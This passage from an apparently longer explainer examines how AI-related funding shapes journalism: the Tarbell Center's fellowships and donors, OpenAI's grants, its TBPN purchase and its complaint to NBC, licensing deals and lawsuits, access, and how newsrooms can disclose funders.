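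Hao has had to correct a figure in her own book, so even people who teach the subject need their numbers checked. A newsroom can pay an independent researcher to spend an hour reading a story's technical paragraphs. The reviewer should have no stake in the company being covered and no veto over the article. This is much cheaper than a salary, but it is hard to arrange on launch day, when the story has to go out within seconds of the embargo lifting.

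### The Tarbell Center

Tarbell, which began in 2022, offers newsrooms a reporter whose salary they don't pay. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes a one-year programme that starts in June with a full-time remote course on AI and journalism, including guest lectures and graded assignments, followed by a week-long summit. Fellows then work in a newsroom from September to May, and some can stay for another year. Most earn between $75,000 and $120,000, depending on experience and city. Senior fellows, who need at least seven years of professional experience, earn up to $135,000.

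Applicants complete a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them, so the host newsroom chooses from people Tarbell has already approved. Past hosts include CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review.

Manifund counts $26.0 million in grants to Tarbell between 2022 and autumn 2026, nearly all of it from two sources.

| Funder | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $23.1 million | 89% |
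| Jaan Tallinn | $2.1 million | 8% |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $593,000 | 2% |
| Future of Life Institute | $150,000 | 0.6% |
| Seven others | $39,000 | 0.2% |

Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, who, like Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. Critics have emphasized this connection, including Crozier (2026) in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The investments are a good reason for Tarbell fellows to disclose their funding when they write about Anthropic or its competitors, but they do not show that Anthropic has any say over the fellows.

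The Tarbell Center sometimes refuses money. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of FTX. That was about 0.1 per cent of Tarbell's funding, whereas refusing Coefficient Giving's money would mean closing most of the programme.

In October 2026 the Tarbell Center pledged to give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* that the center had previously committed about $400,000 over four years, in grants of $1,000 to $20,000. The new grants will usually be between $50,000 and $500,000. The first $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a video podcast that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton were launching with NPR. NPR's "Power and Influence" team got $250,000 to cover how AI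 intersects with politics and money.

Tarbell published a broad list of subjects it wants to support, including frontier AI companies, lobbying and campaign finance, AI in China, labour markets and AI's "transformative potential" (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). The newsrooms keep control of the stories. But Tarbell's donors also spend money to influence AI policy, so NPR's team may have to investigate people who help pay for it. Listeners could reasonably judge the team by whether it examines the Future of Life Institute as closely as Leading the Future, the super PAC that Greg Brockman helps fund.

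### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

Tarbell became controversial because of one article. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven non-profits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) as part of the company's legal fight with Elon Musk. The groups said the subpoenas were far too broad and looked like intimidation.

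Max Tani, the media editor of the news site Semafor, reported that OpenAI then complained privately to NBC that Tarbell had paid the reporter who wrote the story, and that one of Tarbell's funders was the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned. After the complaint, NBC added a disclosure that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that the institute partly funds Tarbell, according to the Washington Examiner.

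OpenAI had a point. The institute was one of the groups complaining about OpenAI, and NBC should have told readers when it published the story that the institute had helped pay for the reporter. NBC later added the disclosure "quietly", in Tani's word, so people who had already read the article were unlikely to see it.

However, the complaint was about the funding and did not dispute the reporting. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said OpenAI was trying to discredit the story "instead of addressing the factual findings". The institute also provides only a tiny share of Tarbell's funding. If NBC had wanted to tell readers who pays for the fellowship, it would have named Coefficient Giving as well.

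### The editorial firewall

Tarbell's defence rests on an editorial firewall, a rule that funders have no say in what journalists cover or how. Crosson says there are two firewalls, one between donors and Tarbell and another between Tarbell and the newsrooms. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks its partners to disclose its support.

Under a standard rule in non-profit journalism, a newsroom may accept money to cover a particular topic but gives the donor no right to review the coverage. The Allbritton Journalism Institute, which publishes the Washington news site NOTUS, follows the Institute for Nonprofit News's wording of this rule.

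Richard Tofel, former president of the investigative non-profit ProPublica, thinks donors are no more corrupting than advertisers. Good newspapers worked out long ago how to keep advertisers away from reporters, and he says the same rules adapt easily to donors (interview in Cattel, 2026, *Dick Tofel on Protecting Editorial Independence in Nonprofit Journalism*).

The fellows' work is some evidence that the firewall holds. Tani credits them with legitimate scoops, including stories favourable to AI and stories critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The host newsroom's editors supervise them, and without a fellow the newsroom would often have no AI reporter.

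The comparison with advertising is weaker for a fellowship. Tarbell fellows, like the Horizon fellows in Congress, work for one organisation while another pays them. A carmaker that buys a page in a newspaper doesn't pay the motoring correspondent's salary or choose the shortlist for the job. A firewall can stop a donor from changing a story, but it takes effect only after the donor has chosen the subject.

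Tani agreed that newsrooms short of money would find it hard to turn down a free, hard-working reporter. But he thought editors "may want to think twice" about taking journalists from an organisation with an ideological point of view on such a big story when trust in the media was at a record low. Semafor itself had taken a Tarbell fellow but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

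His argument concerns what readers believe, so it holds even if every fellow is fair. A reader who learns about the funding from a hostile politician may discount the whole article. Early disclosure is therefore more valuable, but some readers will distrust the article however well the newsroom explains the funding. An editor who can afford the reporter's salary should pay it.

*Transformer*, the newsletter that Hashim edits and Tarbell publishes, has a different solution. Its *Editorial standards and ethics* discloses to readers that Coefficient Giving is its main funder and that the newsletter has core views about AI. A general news organisation such as NBC cannot easily do the same, because it does not present itself as having such a point of view.

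### Money from OpenAI

AI companies pay for journalism too. In October 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced a $10 million programme with the Lenfest Institute, a non-profit that supports local news. Half was cash and half was credit for the companies' products, and each newsroom got $500,000 to hire an AI specialist for two years (Axios, *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project*, 2024). In September 2026 OpenAI alone added another $10 million, again half in credits.

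These specialists are engineers who build tools. One at The Philadelphia Inquirer made a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archive (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). So the money affects AGI coverage less directly than Tarbell's does. But a newsroom that builds its archive search or translation on OpenAI's products will have to pay for them when its credits run out, and it may want to stay on good terms with the company.

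OpenAI has also supported the American Journalism Project, which funds non-profit local newsrooms. It gave $5 million plus $5 million in credits in 2023, then committed another $5 million plus $3 million in credits in 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*. The American Journalism Project's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires donors to agree to the newsrooms' editorial independence. The project refuses money from political parties and candidates but accepts it from corporations, including those that lobby.

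Tofel, the former president of ProPublica, calculated in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026) that OpenAI had given US newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years. That total, which excludes several big one-off gifts, was many times what Google or Microsoft had given. Anthropic had not yet started giving. Tofel disclosed that Lenfest and the American Journalism Project are occasional clients of his.

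Tofel would not refuse OpenAI's money. He has long opposed vetting donors, because a newsroom that blacklists some might seem unable to cover them fairly and might seem to endorse the rest. But he warned newsrooms to treat OpenAI's support as marketing, which may also be meant to soften demands for regulation. He expects the support to stop eventually, as he says Facebook's and Google's did. He also thinks any newsroom that accepts it should spend a comparable amount on investigating AI companies.

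Tofel wrote that OpenAI had spent about as much on one congressional primary in Manhattan as it had given newsrooms through Lenfest. If he meant the campaign against Alex Bores, that money came from Leading the Future, a group OpenAI says it has never funded.

Tofel is much less worried about individuals who got rich from AI, because there will be many of them and their motives will vary. That may prove right for journalism as a whole, but it offers little reassurance about Tarbell, which gets 89 per cent of its money from one organisation.

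The two sides have spent similar sums on journalism, except for one very large purchase by OpenAI:

| Payment | Amount | What it mainly buys |
|---|---|---|
| Grants to Tarbell, 2022–26 | $26.0 million | Reporters and reporting on AI |
| OpenAI's cash grants to US newsrooms | $25 million | Engineers, AI tools and newsroom projects |
| OpenAI's purchase of TBPN in 2026 | Reportedly "low hundreds of millions" of dollars | A daily technology talk show |

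Some of OpenAI's giving now goes through the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2026 the foundation gave $50 million to 163 non-profits, including 29 journalistic organisations, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Who wins, who sues, who pays the price*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that all but one of the foundation's board members also sit on the company's board. A newsroom that discloses a grant only as coming from "a charitable foundation" would therefore be hiding the funder's ties to OpenAI.

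### A talk show with an owner

In April 2026, OpenAI bought TBPN, a show that covers technology companies in the style of sports television and has a small but influential audience. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's public affairs, told Semafor that the contract guarantees editorial independence. He said the show would be more effective the more people recognised it as independent.

This gives OpenAI a reason to keep its promise of independence, but that independence is useful to OpenAI partly because it makes the show more persuasive. If OpenAI interferes, TBPN's hosts can only resign, whereas a newspaper can return a grant if the donor interferes. Reporters who quote an OpenAI executive's remarks on the show should add that OpenAI owns the show, as they would if the remarks had appeared on the company's blog.

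The purchase also makes OpenAI's complaint to NBC look selective. If OpenAI thinks readers should know who pays a junior reporter, it can hardly object when others mention that it owns TBPN.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

Many publishers sell AI companies the right to use their articles. Others are suing AI companies for copyright infringement, and some do both. The Columbia Journalism Review noted that some publishers have sued a company that had previously given them money. In October 2026 USA Today Co. sued OpenAI for more than $250 million, and a group of Canadian publishers sued Anthropic. The same month, Google signed licensing deals with more than 400 publications.

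Axios has one of the closest relationships with OpenAI. Under a three-year deal, OpenAI pays to start 13 local newsletters and gives staff free access to its tools, while Axios lets OpenAI train models on its free articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *Axios wants to save local news with AI* quotes Axios's chief executive, Jim VandeHei, as saying that a publisher should accept a deal if the payment feels fair. Critics told the magazine that the deal lets OpenAI pick local journalism's winners and improve its own reputation. VandeHei is very enthusiastic about AI and has said that people who find it overhyped are "on drugs or just not using it correctly". His enthusiasm may have led to the deal rather than resulted from it, since he also praises Claude, a competitor's product.

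A lawsuit creates the opposite incentive. A publisher seeking damages benefits if the public thinks AI companies are thieves. A.G. Sulzberger, the publisher of the New York Times, has called them roughly that, according to the headline of The New Republic's *Big Tech Is a Thief and a Liar*. The damages sought are also far bigger than the grants, with USA Today Co. alone asking for ten times what Tofel says OpenAI has given all American newsrooms.

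The Wall Street Journal, whose owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI, is friendlier to AI than the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI. The papers' different readers and traditions probably explain more of this gap than those interests do. In the study of American dailies by Vicsek and her co-authors, the Journal was already much friendlier in 2021 and 2022, before the Times sued in December 2023 and the Journal's owner made its deal in 2024.

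### The price of access

A company can also reward reporters with access rather than money. OpenAI decides who joins its closed briefings, who gets launch materials early and who interviews its executives. Reporters left out of the Astra briefing could not have asked Brockman whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and their stories would have appeared later than those of reporters who attended. Reporters who expect to need another invitation therefore have a reason to ask gentler questions.

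There is little direct evidence that access softens coverage in AI journalism. Tani cites an observer who contrasted Sam Altman's reflective interview with Ezra Klein in 2021 with his more combative appearance on the New York Times podcast *Hard Fork* in 2025. The contrast suggests OpenAI had become less patient with journalists, but Altman still appeared on the podcast. To show that access softens coverage, someone would have to find reporters who lost access after a critical story, or compare the questions asked by reporters with and without access.

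An embargo that bars reporters from contacting outside sources until it ends leaves them with only the company's account. The US Food and Drug Administration imposed this condition in 2014 when it briefed selected reporters on new tobacco regulations. A newsroom should refuse such terms from an AI company and publish an hour later, after someone independent has read the material. When a company sets conditions for an interview, the newsroom can also tell readers what they were.

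### How money could bias coverage

**Topic choice** is the route with the best evidence, because funders announce which topics they want covered. Tarbell lists its priorities, and NPR's grant pays for a particular subject. The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. But the stories it described also covered deepfakes, cheating, energy use and chatbots that might encourage self-harm, all of which reporters without Tarbell money cover too. The review had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the fellows chose differently from other reporters on the same desk.

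Readers gain if a fellow adds stories that a newsroom would otherwise have missed, so paying for more coverage of a subject is not necessarily bias. But subsidised subjects could push out others, especially when a newsroom cuts staff. NBC announced big layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow had started. Someone else paid the fellow's salary, so a donor-funded beat may survive cuts that end other beats.

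Hiring can shape coverage even if no one tells reporters what to write. Tarbell says it selects fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment", the Washington Examiner reported. Outsiders could test this if Tarbell published anonymous data on the views of accepted and rejected applicants. Its first big grant, $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, shows how selection works. Roose told his readers that AGI was probably coming soon in March 2025, long before the grant, so the money cannot have caused his opinion, though it will help more people hear it.

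Self-censorship is the hardest to detect, since a story that nobody writes leaves no trace. The available testimony is reassuring, but people who have accepted money are unlikely to say that it influenced them, and may not know if it did. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter. Ben Werdmuller, who took part in the Lenfest programme as ProPublica's technology director, wrote in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he felt no pressure to abandon the newsroom's very cautious approach to AI.

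Tani found one case in which funding did keep someone quiet: a leading expert on ethics in non-profit media declined to comment on the Tarbell arrangement because of ties to one of the organisations involved. The expert was right to decline, but as more of the field takes money from one side or the other, fewer people are free to criticise it.

Researchers could get better evidence than this. The Tow Center at Columbia University keeps a public tracker of deals and disputes between publishers and AI companies. In a content analysis, researchers could count critical stories about OpenAI at newsrooms before and after they accepted its money, and compare the change with that at similar newsrooms that took none. If critical stories fell only at the newsrooms that accepted money, that would be good evidence of influence.

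### A model disclosure

In a survey by the research organisation NORC, 68 per cent of 293 non-profit newsrooms had a written policy on disclosing funders. Among 138 for-profit newsrooms that had accepted grants, 72 per cent had no such policy, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. Many of the newsrooms that host Tarbell fellows are for-profit.

Axios ends its article on the American Journalism Project with a useful example of disclosure, which shows readers what each side gets. Axios says that OpenAI has access to part of its archive, helps fund its expansion into several cities and provides AI tools, and that Axios has editorial independence. Tofel adds that newsrooms should name the company that originally gave the money, not just the intermediary that passed it on.

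Some articles will need more than one disclosure. USA Today is among the Tarbell Center's partner newsrooms, and its owner is suing OpenAI. If a fellow there wrote about OpenAI, the note could read:

"The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays this reporter's salary. Most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, which also funds work on catastrophic risks from AI. USA Today's owner is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. USA Today's editors assigned and edited this article, and no funder saw it before publication."

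A newsroom should include the last sentence only if it is true. A newspaper with a Lenfest engineer could write, "OpenAI, the subject of this article, helps pay for an engineer at this newspaper through the Lenfest Institute." The disclosure should come where the story first mentions the funder, because many readers never reach the end. A newsroom that forgets the disclosure and adds it later should say so and give the date, as it would with any other correction.
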